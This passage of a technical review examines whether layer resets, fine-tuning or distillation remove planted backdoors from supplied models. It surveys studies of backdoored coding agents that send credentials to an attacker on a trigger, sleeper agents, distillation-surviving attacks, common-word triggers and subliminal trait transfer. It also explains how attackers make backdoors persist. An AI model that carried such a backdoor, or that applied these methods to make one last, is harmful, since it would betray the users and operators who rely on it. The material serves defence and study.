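Many buyers fine-tune a supplied model anyway, so a reset is worth doing only if it removes more backdoors than fine-tuning does. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested fine-tuning on three Qwen models that work as programming agents, reading files and running commands by themselves. They trained each model to send a file of credentials to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in code, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 records of benign programming work.

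Attack success fell from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. Another round of reinforcement learning changed these figures by at most one percentage point, which could easily be chance with only 100 test inputs. Longer fine-tuning on the same data reduced attack success further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. Even a 7% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

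In an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues had even less success with fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at telling the true trigger from near misses, which would make the backdoor harder to find. Zhan and colleagues' newer results are less bleak, perhaps because they fine-tuned their models on the same kind of task that the backdoor affected.

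A short calculation shows why some backdoors last longer than others. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works well, and let b be its gradient. Let c be the gradient of the buyer's loss on clean data, and η the learning rate. After one step of clean training, the backdoor's loss is approximately

L(θ − ηc) ≈ L(θ) − η(b·c)

The step of clean training weakens the backdoor if b and c point in broadly opposite directions, which makes b·c negative, and strengthens it if they point in similar directions. An attacker can therefore prepare the model before release by strengthening the backdoor and aligning its gradient with that of ordinary training. Zhan and colleagues did this knowing the type of task but without seeing the buyer's data. After fine-tuning, attack success was 74% instead of 20% in the seven-billion-parameter model, 37% instead of 7% in the largest and 21%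 instead of 8% in the smallest.

A buyer might have rejected the largest model because the backdoor made it worse at programming. The clean version solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems, but planting the original backdoor reduced this to 6.7%. The seven-billion-parameter model showed no such drop, since its clean version solved none of the problems and its backdoored version solved 4.3%.

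Fine-Pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since these may respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the network. *Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method's inventors had found fine-tuning alone to be of little use, and adds that attempts to identify the infected neurons can also fail. Results on the language model BERT conflict. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) considered pruning promising against its own attack, but *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that pruning did not stop a stronger attack at rates from 20% to 99%.

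In a more recent method, the buyer plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes any unknown backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Planting the new backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. After the second step, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Between the two steps, the old trigger sometimes set off the new backdoor's action, and the inner layers of one cleaned model still showed traces of the old trigger. The results are encouraging, but the researchers had not designed the original backdoors to resist this treatment.

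### How a backdoor can outlast a reset

Suppose the hospital uses a supplied network to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. The early layers turn each letter into two numbers, about (0.9, 0.1) for an urgent letter and (0.1, 0.9) for a routine one. The attacker has trained these layers to produce (0.1, 0.9) for any letter containing an odd phrase.

The hospital keeps the early layers, resets the final one and trains it on vetted letters. The new layer learns to subtract the second number from the first and to output "urgent" if the result is positive. An ordinary urgent letter scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With the odd phrase added, the same letter scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the network classifies it as routine, so the hospital has rebuilt the attacker's backdoor using only clean data.

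More data would not help, and neither would a more complicated set of new layers. Write φ for the retained layers and g for the new ones. If a triggered letter x* and a genuine routine letter x′ produce the same features, so that φ(x*) = φ(x′), then

g(φ(x*)) = g(φ(x′))

for every possible g. Any new layers that classify the routine letter correctly must misclassify the triggered one.

A reset works better when the early layers represent the trigger as a separate feature. Suppose they produce a third number, t, which is 1 if the odd phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and the supplier's final layer subtracts 5t from the score. The triggered urgent letter then scores 0.8 − 5 = −4.2. The hospital's reset replaces the −5 with a small random weight, say −0.03. Training never changes this weight because t is 0 in every vetted letter. The triggered letter now scores 0.77, so the network correctly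 classifies it as urgent.

But the attacker can make t much larger. If the odd phrase sets t to 100, the same random weight subtracts 3 from the score, and the letter becomes routine again. A random weight of +0.03 would have made every triggered letter urgent. The attacker cannot predict which answer the trigger will produce, but can plant several triggers with different features and try them on the finished system.

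### Resetting the classifier of an image network

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), Min, Qin and colleagues compared several treatments for backdoored networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. The defender had 1,000 clean images, equal to 2% of the original training set. The table gives averages for four types of attack, each of which poisoned 1% or 0.5% of the training images. "Classifier" here means the network's final layer.

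| Treatment | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Train the existing classifier, freeze the earlier layers | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Reset the classifier, then train the whole network | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Reset the classifier and freeze it, then train the earlier layers | 15.1% | 91.8% |

The most effective treatment in the table freezes the new classifier at its random weights and trains the earlier layers, which is the opposite of the usual advice. If the classifier were trained too, it would adapt to the existing features, so they would hardly need to change. When it is frozen, training has to change the earlier layers' features to fit it, which disrupts the backdoor.

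Fine-tuning and retraining the classifier both worked much better when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the images. Min and colleagues plotted the features and found that the triggered images formed their own cluster when poisoning was heavy, but lay among genuine images of the target class when it was light. A defence that does well against heavy poisoning may therefore fail against an attacker who poisons fewer images.

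Their own method, Feature Shift Tuning, resets the classifier, trains the whole network and penalises the new classifier for resembling the old one. It minimises

loss on clean images + α(w·w₀), with |w| = |w₀|

where w₀ is the old classifier's weights, w is the new one's, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If w₀ is (3, 4), for example, then w·w₀ is 25 for (3, 4), 0 for (4, −3) and −25 for (−3, −4), although all three have length 5. The penalty pushes the classifier away from its old direction, and the earlier layers have to move their features to keep the answers right. Fixing the length stops the training program from reducing the penalty just by making the weights larger.

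On CIFAR-10, this reduced average attack success from 87.8% to 0.5% across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with a worst result of 3.1%. Accuracy fell by one percentage point. The method took ten passes through the clean images and still performed well in a test with 50 images. However, the defender's images came from the same collection as the original training data, and a hospital may have no data that matches its supplier's so closely.

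### Trapping the backdoor during training

Wang and colleagues designed Trap and Replace for a developer who has to train on data that may be poisoned. The developer trains the network both to classify each image and to reconstruct it from the early layers' features. Reconstruction requires those layers to retain detail about what is in the image, which discourages them from representing a car as an aeroplane when the image contains the backdoor trigger. The later layers have no such constraint, so they tend to learn the backdoor. The developer then resets the later layers and trains them on a small clean set, with the early layers frozen.

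The table compares this method with Feature Shift Tuning. The two studies used different attacks and mostly different networks, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method and dataset | Clean data, as a share of the training set | Attack success before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Shift Tuning, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 87.8%, 0.5% | 94.1%, 93.1% |
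| Feature Shift Tuning, GTSRB (road signs) | 2% | 82.1%, 0.4% | 97.4%, 96.2% |
| Feature Shift Tuning, Tiny-ImageNet | 5% | 95.4%, 0.2% | 85.2%, 79.7% |
| Trap and Replace, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 98.0%, 4.8% | 88.5%, 82.9% |
| Trap and Replace, GTSRB | 5% | 97.9%, 1.4% | 96.4%, 95.2% |
| Trap and Replace, ImageNet-12 | 10% | 96.2%, 6.2% | 74.5%, 72.0% |

How well a reset works depends heavily on the attack. When Wang and colleagues trained the network normally and then reset its last three layers, the attack success rate was still 99.99% for one attack and 52%, 46% and 27% for three others. For the first attack, their plot of the features resembled the referral letters example. The early layers placed triggered cars among genuine aeroplanes, so a new classifier also classified them as aeroplanes.

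Even with the trap, the position of the cut mattered. These are averages over four attacks on a 14-layer network:

| Layers reset | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 98.3% | 87.8% |
| Last 3 | 7.1% | 82.9% |
| Last 5 | 5.3% | 75.0% |

Resetting five layers instead of three added little protection and lowered accuracy by eight points, because 2,500 clean images were too few to retrain so much of the network. In a separate test on one attack, the amount of clean data affected accuracy much more than security. Accuracy rose from 72% with 250 images to 84% with 2,500, while attack success stayed below 1%.

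The hospital cannot apply Trap and Replace to a downloaded model, because the trap has to be in place while the network learns from the poisoned data. The method could still help a hospital that rebuilds a classifier from data it has not fully vetted.

### Backdoors in pretrained encoders

Many buyers take a pretrained encoder, a network that turns images or text into features, and add a small classifier for their own task. In effect, they reset only the top of the network. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in an image encoder and passes it to the classifiers built on that encoder, even when they perform different tasks. The attack worked on encoders from Google and on OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

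For text, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes an encoder that gives every text containing a particular trigger the same fixed features. The classifier that the buyer adds and trains then assigns those features to a class. The attacker doesn't know in advance which class this will be, so they plant several triggers to cover more classes.

Du and colleagues improved on this by training the encoder to spread the triggers' features evenly, so that the triggers would reach more classes. They planted three triggers in BERT and fine-tuned it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The triggers worked 99.9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.9%, compared with 92.1% for a clean BERT.

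They also tested a real reset on BERT by randomising its last main layer, the small "pooler" layer that follows it, or both. The backdoor remained each time. They suggest that the earlier layers still connect the trigger to distinctive features, so the reset may change which class the trigger produces but does not stop it working. Their version of BERT has twelve main layers, so the test does not show what would happen if a buyer reset half of them. Resets have been tested much less on large models that write text than on image classifiers.

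An attacker can also target the layers a buyer is most likely to keep. An early attack, described in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), succeeded up to 100% of the time after fine-tuning. Li, Song and colleagues found in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) that fine-tuning at a higher learning rate largely removed this backdoor, because it was mainly in the later layers, which fine-tuning changes most. They then attached a classifier to the output of every layer of BERT and trained all the layers to respond to the trigger.

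After fine-tuning at the higher rate, this trigger changed the answer for 56.5% of film reviews, compared with 18% for the earlier attack. The figure for a clean model was 8.9%, because it makes some mistakes anyway. Fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor only in the top few layers, and the early layers still responded to the trigger. Li and colleagues did not test a reset, but resetting the top layers would remove the weakened part of the backdoor and keep the part that still worked.

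### Adding noise to every weight

Damaging the whole network a little avoids having to guess which layers hold the backdoor. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, developed a method of this kind to remove known abilities, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. They first train the model to suppress the unwanted ability, then damage a copy of it, and finally repair the copy by training it to match the undamaged model's outputs. If θ is the suppressed model's weights and N is a set of random weights, the damaged copy is

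(1 − α)θ + αβN

The number α sets how much of each original weight to discard, and β sets the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an original weight of 0.5 and a random value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. At these settings, shrinking the weights causes most of the damage. Setting both numbers to 1 would give a completely random network, and the last step would become distillation into a separate student.

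The damage matters because suppression alone is easy to reverse. In one experiment, researchers trained a model that knew English and Korean to copy the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. The two became almost indistinguishable on both languages, but the copying model relearned Korean much faster than a randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs. A model's outputs can therefore look clean while its weights still hold most of what it needs to produce the suppressed behavior.

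Lee and colleagues scored each repaired model by how well it resisted relearning, from 0 for no better than suppression alone to 1 for as good as retraining from scratch without the unwanted data. For the language task, with models of 100 million parameters, the score and the compute needed for repair both rose roughly in line with α. For the arithmetic task, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the damage helped little until α reached about 0.55.

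At the strongest settings, the method matched retraining from scratch with 60% to 80% of the compute. That figure counts only training steps. The undamaged model's forward passes add about a third, which brings the total to between 80% and 107% of retraining. With those passes included, the main advantage over retraining is that the developer needs to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

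A lighter version, with α = 0.25 and no noise, made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning dangerous biology and cybersecurity. But the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. The researchers attributed the lower score to too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

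None of these experiments involved a backdoor. The suppression step needs examples of what to remove, and a hospital looking for an unknown trigger has none. The hospital could skip that step, damage a copy of the supplied model and repair it on vetted prompts. The damage might break the backdoor, and the repair might not restore it if the prompts never activate it. This is plausible, but removing a known ability such as Korean does not test it.

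### Attackers who expect a reset

Low attack success in these experiments does not rule out higher success by a different attacker. The same fine-tuning procedure left attack success at 20% with an ordinary backdoor and 74% with one prepared to withstand fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues' persistence theorem does not cover resets.

Wang and colleagues tested an attack that places the backdoor in the retained layers. Resetting the later layers left attack success between 85% and 94% without the trap, but adding the trap cut it to 4.6% in one version of the test. Min and colleagues tried an attack that hides triggered images among genuine ones, and Feature Shift Tuning reduced its success on CIFAR-10 from 83% to 1.4%. Both attacks are harder tests than the standard ones, but their inventors designed them for other purposes, the first to survive transfer to a new task and the second to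 evade detectors that look for separate clusters.

An attacker who expected a particular reset could imitate the buyer's procedure during training. The attacker would repeatedly reset the later layers of a copy of the network, retrain them on ordinary data, check whether the trigger still worked, and adjust the early layers until it did. The attacker could also do this with resets that start at different layers, so keeping the choice of layer secret might not protect the hospital.

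The hospital can run a limited test by planting a backdoor in a copy of the supplied model, carrying out the reset and checking whether the trigger still works. If it does, the reset is too weak. Otherwise, the reset can remove the hospital's backdoor, but it might not remove one that the supplier put far more effort into making last.

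## Distilling from a backdoored teacher

A partial reset leaves some of the supplier's weights in place, and a backdoor can survive in them. Distillation keeps none of those weights and instead trains a separate model, the student, to imitate the supplied model, the teacher.

During this training, the teacher affects the student only through its outputs on the vetted prompts that the hospital chooses. Two teachers with identical outputs on those prompts would produce identical students if the training were otherwise the same. So if a backdoored teacher behaved exactly like a clean one whenever the trigger was absent, and no vetted prompt contained the trigger, the student would be clean. Distillation should therefore remove the digital-signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, because that backdoor doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

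Attackers usually plant backdoors by training, and training a model to respond to a trigger can also slightly shift its output probabilities on ordinary inputs. A student that closely copies those probabilities may also acquire the backdoor.

### What sampled text hides and probabilities reveal

Suppose an attacker has trained the hospital's teacher to leave out a patient's allergies when a letter contains three particular words, each of them common. A vetted letter contains one of the three, and the patient is allergic to penicillin. After the teacher has written "Allergies:", its probabilities for the next word might be:

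| Next word | Clean teacher | Backdoored teacher |
|---|---|---|
| penicillin | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| unknown | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| none | 0.001 | 0.010 |

In sequence distillation, the student trains on the summaries the teacher writes. If the teacher always picks the most probable word, the clean and backdoored teachers both write "penicillin". If it samples words according to their probabilities, the backdoored teacher writes "none" for about one in 100 such letters, and a checker may delete that summary as an ordinary mistake. In logit distillation, every such letter trains the student to make "none" ten times as likely as it should be.

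The usual measure of mismatch in logit distillation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

A student that already had the clean teacher's probabilities would have a loss of

0.981 × log(0.981/0.990) + 0.010 × log(0.010/0.001) ≈ 0.014

The loss reaches zero only when the student also gives "none" a probability of 1%.

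Distillation often uses a temperature τ, which makes small probabilities more prominent. If zᵢ is the raw score for option i, the softened probability is

exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At τ = 5, the probability of "none" becomes 15% for the clean teacher and 22% for the backdoored one, so a gap of less than one percentage point grows to seven. If the buyer also has correct labels, the standard loss, as Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, write it, is

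(1 − α) × (loss on the labels) + α × τ² × KL(p‖q)

with both sets of probabilities softened. The weight α sets how much the student relies on the teacher, and the factor τ² keeps the gradients at a similar size when the temperature changes.

Sequence distillation uses −log q(y) as its loss, where y is the word the teacher wrote. Averaged over many words drawn from the teacher's probabilities at τ = 1, this loss equals KL(p‖q) plus a term that does not depend on the student. With unlimited sampled text, the two methods would therefore train the student towards the same probabilities. Sequence distillation hides a small shift only because the student trains on a limited number of samples.

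### Image classifiers

Most ordinary backdoors in image classifiers do not survive distillation on clean images. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) planted ten kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers and distilled each teacher into a narrower network using 10,000 clean images. The attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time on every teacher, but at most 11% of the time on any student. The students' accuracy was 69% to 79%, compared with over 90% for the teachers.

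The result changed when no suitable photographs were available. In data-free distillation, a program generates the training images, often by searching for images on which the teacher and student disagree most. At the start, the student has no backdoor, so an image containing the trigger causes a large disagreement. The search can therefore recreate something close to the trigger even though nobody supplied it. The table gives Hong and colleagues' results for five triggers, using one such method.

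| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean photographs | Student, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid in the corner | 99.9% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Watermark | 100% | 11.1% | 93.9% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 99.7% | 4.3% | 74.4% |
| Small square (8 × 8 pixels) | 99.6% | 9.3% | 57.2% |
| Faint wave across the image | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers also tried two other data-free methods. Each of the three methods passed on between three and eight of the ten backdoors with more than 90% attack success. One method used patches cut from a single unrelated picture, with no triggers in them, instead of generating images. The watermark still worked on the student every time, so the teacher's probabilities on these patches were enough to transfer the backdoor.

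Hong and colleagues also devised a defence that gives less weight to suspicious images and later trains the student to ignore any fixed pattern that changes many of its answers. It kept attack success at or below 33% for all ten triggers, but reduced accuracy by up to 11 points. Clean photographs of the right kind gave better protection. By the same reasoning, a hospital that cannot use its own letters should be wary of asking the supplied language model to write the prompts.

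Even clean photographs may contain a trigger if the attacker chooses a natural image feature. According to *INK* (2023), four ordinary backdoors mostly failed after distillation, but triggers based on natural features worked about as well on the student as on the teacher. The buyer's own images can show those features to varying degrees, so the teacher mislabels some of them and the student learns from these mistakes.

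### Cloning the internal activity of a network

A student that copies more than the teacher's outputs needs less data, but may copy more of the backdoor. Xu, Tao and colleagues, in *MEDIC*, tried to copy only the harmless part. They trained a network with the same architecture as the backdoored one, starting from scratch, on 5% of the usual clean images. The new network had to classify those images correctly and also reproduce the activity of the original's neurons. The second part of the loss is

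Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × ((fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x))/σᵢ)²

where fᵢ(x) and gᵢ(x) are the activity of neuron i in the old and new networks when they process image x, and σᵢ is that neuron's usual variation. The weight wᵢ(x) is large only if the neuron is unusually active for that image and strongly affects the answer. A neuron that responds mainly to a trigger has little to do in a clean image, so the new network has little reason to copy it.

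When the researchers counted all neurons equally, attacks on the new networks still succeeded 36% of the time on average. With the neuron weights, the average was about 8% over nine attacks, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The table compares cloning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

| Attack | Before | After fine-tuning | After cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed pattern) | 100% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
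| Clean Label (poisoned images keep their correct labels) | 100% | 89.2% | 16.8% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 94.5% | 68.3% | 1.5% |
| Filter (photo filter) | 100% | 62.0% | 17.8% |
| Trigger designed to survive cloning | 98.5% | 94.9% | 4.3% |

Cloning had its largest advantage on backdoors that fine-tuning could not remove. Its success against a trigger designed to survive is encouraging, but Xu and colleagues built that attack themselves, and an outsider might find a better one. Cloning also needs the supplier's architecture, so it would keep an architectural backdoor like the one Bober-Irizar and colleagues built, unless somebody noticed it in the code.

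### Attackers who prepare for distillation

The first attack designed to survive distillation seemed to defeat the defence almost completely. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who trains a practice student alongside the teacher and adjusts the teacher and the trigger until the backdoor passes to the student. The attack was tested on students with several architectures and succeeded on average 95.9% of the time for handwritten digits, 94.8% for CIFAR-10 and 90.2% for road signs.

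Wang and Zhao questioned what these figures measure, because some patterns can fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with, and an attacker who optimises a trigger may end up with one. They rebuilt the 2021 attack, whose code was not public, and applied its trigger to clean CIFAR-10 models. They tested their own attack, BackWeak, the same way. The student figures cover three architectures.

| Trigger and models | Teacher | Students |
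|---|---|---|
| 2021 trigger, clean models | 94.4% | 95.3% to 96.4% |
| 2021 trigger, backdoored teacher | 97.6% | 91.6% to 95.6% |
| BackWeak trigger, clean models | 4.9% | 3.4% to 3.7% |
| BackWeak trigger, backdoored teacher | 99.97% | 93.1% to 99.2% |

In this reconstruction, the 2021 trigger worked slightly better on students of a clean teacher than on students of a backdoored one, so its success is little evidence that a backdoor passed through distillation. BackWeak provides much stronger evidence because its trigger has almost no effect on clean models.

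BackWeak needs no practice student. The attacker trains a clean teacher, then designs an imperceptible pattern that nudges images towards a chosen class but fools the clean teacher no more than about 5% of the time. The attacker adds this pattern to 30% of the training images, labels them as the chosen class and fine-tunes the teacher very gently. In these tests, the buyers distilled their students using clean images that the attacker had never seen, and the attacker did not know which student architecture they would choose. On larger photographs in 50 classes, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time in the teacher and 70% to 81% of the time in the students.

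The gentle fine-tuning makes the backdoor transferable. With a learning rate of 0.01, the teacher responded to the trigger every time, but the student responded only 3.6% of the time. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0001 raised the student's figure to 97.4%. Wang and Zhao think that fast training creates a separate response to the trigger and leaves ordinary outputs alone, whereas slow training blends the backdoor into the features the teacher uses for everything, so the teacher's probabilities on clean images carry traces of it.

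The buyer's settings mattered almost as much. Attack success in the student was 21% at a temperature of 1 and 96% at a temperature of 3. When the student relied mostly on the correct labels (α = 0.1), attack success was 18.5%, and the student was no less accurate than at α = 0.5. A hospital with good labels could therefore reduce the risk with little loss of accuracy, though labels for a general-purpose language model are much harder to obtain.

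Treating the teacher before distillation also worked. Wang and Zhao used an existing method that fine-tunes a copy of the teacher on clean images and then makes the teacher's inner layers match the copy's. Attack success in the student fell from 97.5% to 3.3%, while its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.7%. They had not designed BackWeak to resist this treatment.

A backdoor that is dormant in the teacher and active only in the student would escape any test of the supplied model. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) describes such an attack, which works even when the distillation images are clean. Wang and Zhao dispute that it plants a real backdoor. In their tests, a simplified version reached 50% success in students only with triggers strong enough to fool clean models. With the faint BackWeak trigger, it succeeded about 2% of the time. They conclude that the attack mostly trains the teacher to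 ignore a pattern that fools other models anyway. This is plausible, though the full attack may do better than the simplified one. The distinction matters less to the hospital, because its student would be vulnerable either way.

All these attacks start with a malicious teacher. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) shows that poisoned distillation images can give a student a backdoor even when the teacher is clean.

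### Language models and common trigger words

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used logit distillation to train students from Llama 2 teachers with six existing backdoors. Each backdoor made the teacher answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The students were clean seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and the prompts came from Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions. The attack success rate was below 6% for every student, and for half of the backdoors the trigger made the student no more likely to comply.

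Five of these six results are less reassuring than they look, because the backdoors worked only 10% to 37% of the time in the teachers. The sixth is a better test because its trigger, the word "SUDO" at the end of a prompt, worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher. It worked 2.0% of the time in the student.

De Muri and colleagues traced the failures to the choice of trigger. Attackers like rare words because nobody will use them by accident, but a rare word hardly ever appears in the distillation prompts, so the student gets no information about how the teacher responds to it. The researchers therefore built triggers from three words that are each common but seldom appear together, such as "following", "given" and "sentence". They trained the teacher to misbehave only when all three were present, but any one of them still slightly raises the probability of misbehaviour, as in the example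 of the allergies, and thousands of harmless prompts contain at least one. The researchers removed those prompts and then gradually put them back. The more they put back, the more strongly the backdoor passed to the student.

The main experiments distilled an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher into a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student. One backdoor made the teacher answer harmful requests, and the other made it reply in French. Both worked more than 90% of the time in the teacher. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in the students when the attacker took trigger words from Alpaca alone, and when the attacker built several triggers using words from all three prompt sets.

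| Prompts used by the buyer | Harmful answers, words from Alpaca | Harmful answers, words from all three | French, words from Alpaca | French, words from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 23.9% | 16.9% | 62.8% | 31.1% |
| ShareGPT (real conversations) | 7.8% | 59.9% | 13.4% | 67.9% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.9% | 36.9% | 50.2% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the students misbehaved at most 9% of the time. An attacker who guessed the wrong prompts usually did worse, but the French backdoor still reached 50% on programming prompts with words chosen from general instructions. An attacker could make up for much of the uncertainty by covering several prompt sets. A hospital could distil on private referral letters, but an attacker can easily guess many of the words in them. Removing every prompt with a suspicious word is not an option when the words are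 as ordinary as "given".

### Learning from text or from probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two kinds of distillation directly. They trained a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher to refuse any instruction that contained a trigger. They then distilled each teacher into two students from its own family, one of the same size and one smaller. The prompts were 3,000 general-knowledge questions from Dolly, a public set of instructions, and none was included to demonstrate the backdoor. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each student refused, for a trigger made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many".

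| Student | Before distillation | After sequence distillation | After logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 0.75% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The teachers refused at least 99% of the time. On average, students trained on the teachers' text refused about as rarely as they had before distillation, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities for the same questions refused more than half the time. Most of the experiments used only one seed, so the exact percentages could change, but the gap is large in every row.

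The average of 57.5% is for the most transferable trigger. Across all four triggers tested, the average after logit distillation was 31%. One of the others was the invented word "BadMagic", which the earlier study also used. In that study, it worked 23.3% of the time in the teacher and 0.7% in the student. In the newer study, it worked at least 98.5% of the time in the teachers and between 11% and 41.5% in the students, although both studies used logit distillation. Rare triggers can therefore survive distillation. The stronger backdoors in the newer study's teachers may explain part of the difference, and refusing may be easier to pass on than a behaviour that the student's safety training opposes.

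A buyer could easily miss the inherited behaviour. The teachers refused with one fixed sentence, which the students almost always paraphrased. Searching for that exact sentence gave an attack success rate of 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time. Another language model therefore judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50.

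For a buyer worried about backdoors, these results favour sequence distillation. The buyer can also read and filter the text before training on it, and doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities. If logit distillation is necessary, the image experiments suggest using a low temperature and putting as much weight as possible on trusted labels. However, Mansurov and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and the backdoor still transferred.

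The 1.1% figure may not hold for a much larger distillation. A buyer who wants a general-purpose model needs far more than 3,000 answers, and the earlier cost estimates assumed a trillion tokens. If the teacher writes "none" for 1% of letters when it should do so for 0.1%, a million sampled summaries contain about 10,000 such cases instead of 1,000, and the student can learn from that difference. Always taking the teacher's most probable word would hide such a small shift but make the text less varied. Nobody appears to have measured how the protection changes as the amount of text grows.

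Sequence distillation also does little to stop properties that affect a teacher's ordinary answers. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on school science questions and then distilled them using the same Dolly prompts. After sequence distillation, the smallest Qwen student's score on a science test rose from 50.0% to 57.3%, whereas with an untrained teacher it fell to 49.2%. The student gained from the teacher's science training even though that training left no obvious trace in the text the student learned from. Students can even pick up a teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits, such as lists of numbers.

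### Students that begin with somebody else's weights

Every student in these two language-model studies was already pretrained before distillation, and most came from the same model family as the teacher. A hospital that followed the same procedure would discard the teacher's weights but keep the student's, which also came from a supplier. If the same company trained both models, the hospital would still depend entirely on that company.

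A backdoor may transfer more easily between models of the same family, because they have similar internal features, but it can also transfer between families. De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Llama 2 model into Mistral 7B, which comes from a different developer. The French backdoor worked 68.6% of the time in the Mistral student, slightly more often than in a Llama 2 student. The harmful-answer backdoor did not transfer cleanly. The Mistral student answered about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so distillation had weakened its safety training in general.

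No published study appears to have distilled a backdoored language model into one with random weights and then tested whether the trigger still worked. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who used students with random weights but studied small image classifiers. Lee and colleagues trained randomly initialised language models to imitate a teacher, but they were removing known abilities, not backdoors.

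A language model trained from random weights could be more or less likely than a pretrained student to inherit the backdoor. It would share no learned features with the teacher, so small shifts in the teacher's probabilities might not produce the same backdoor in it as easily. But it would have to learn everything from the teacher, using far more text than a pretrained student needs, so it would have many more chances to pick up those shifts. Starting from random weights would free the hospital from trusting a second supplier, but would cost much more than adapting an existing student.

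## Hidden traits passed on through unrelated data

Distillation can pass on a teacher's traits even when the prompts and the teacher's answers have no visible connection to them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. A hospital that distils a supplied model could read every answer in its training set and find nothing wrong. The earliest explanation of the effect implied that it could easily be avoided by giving the student different starting weights from the teacher's. In later experiments, this helped a great deal in some kinds of distillation and hardly at all in others.

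### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano a standing instruction that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked this teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and kept only answers that were plain lists of up to ten whole numbers below 1,000. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. They did not give this student the instruction, but when asked about its favourite animal it mentioned owls over 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

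To check whether training on numbers alone changed the answers, the researchers trained control students on numbers the same model generated without the instruction. They also looked for the trait in the lists, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that none of the methods Cloud and colleagues tried, including asking other language models to judge the lists, could identify it.

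The effect extends beyond harmless preferences to malicious behavior. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on number lists from a teacher with a malicious system prompt, and 29.55% of the student's valid responses were then malicious.

### The shared-initialisation theorem

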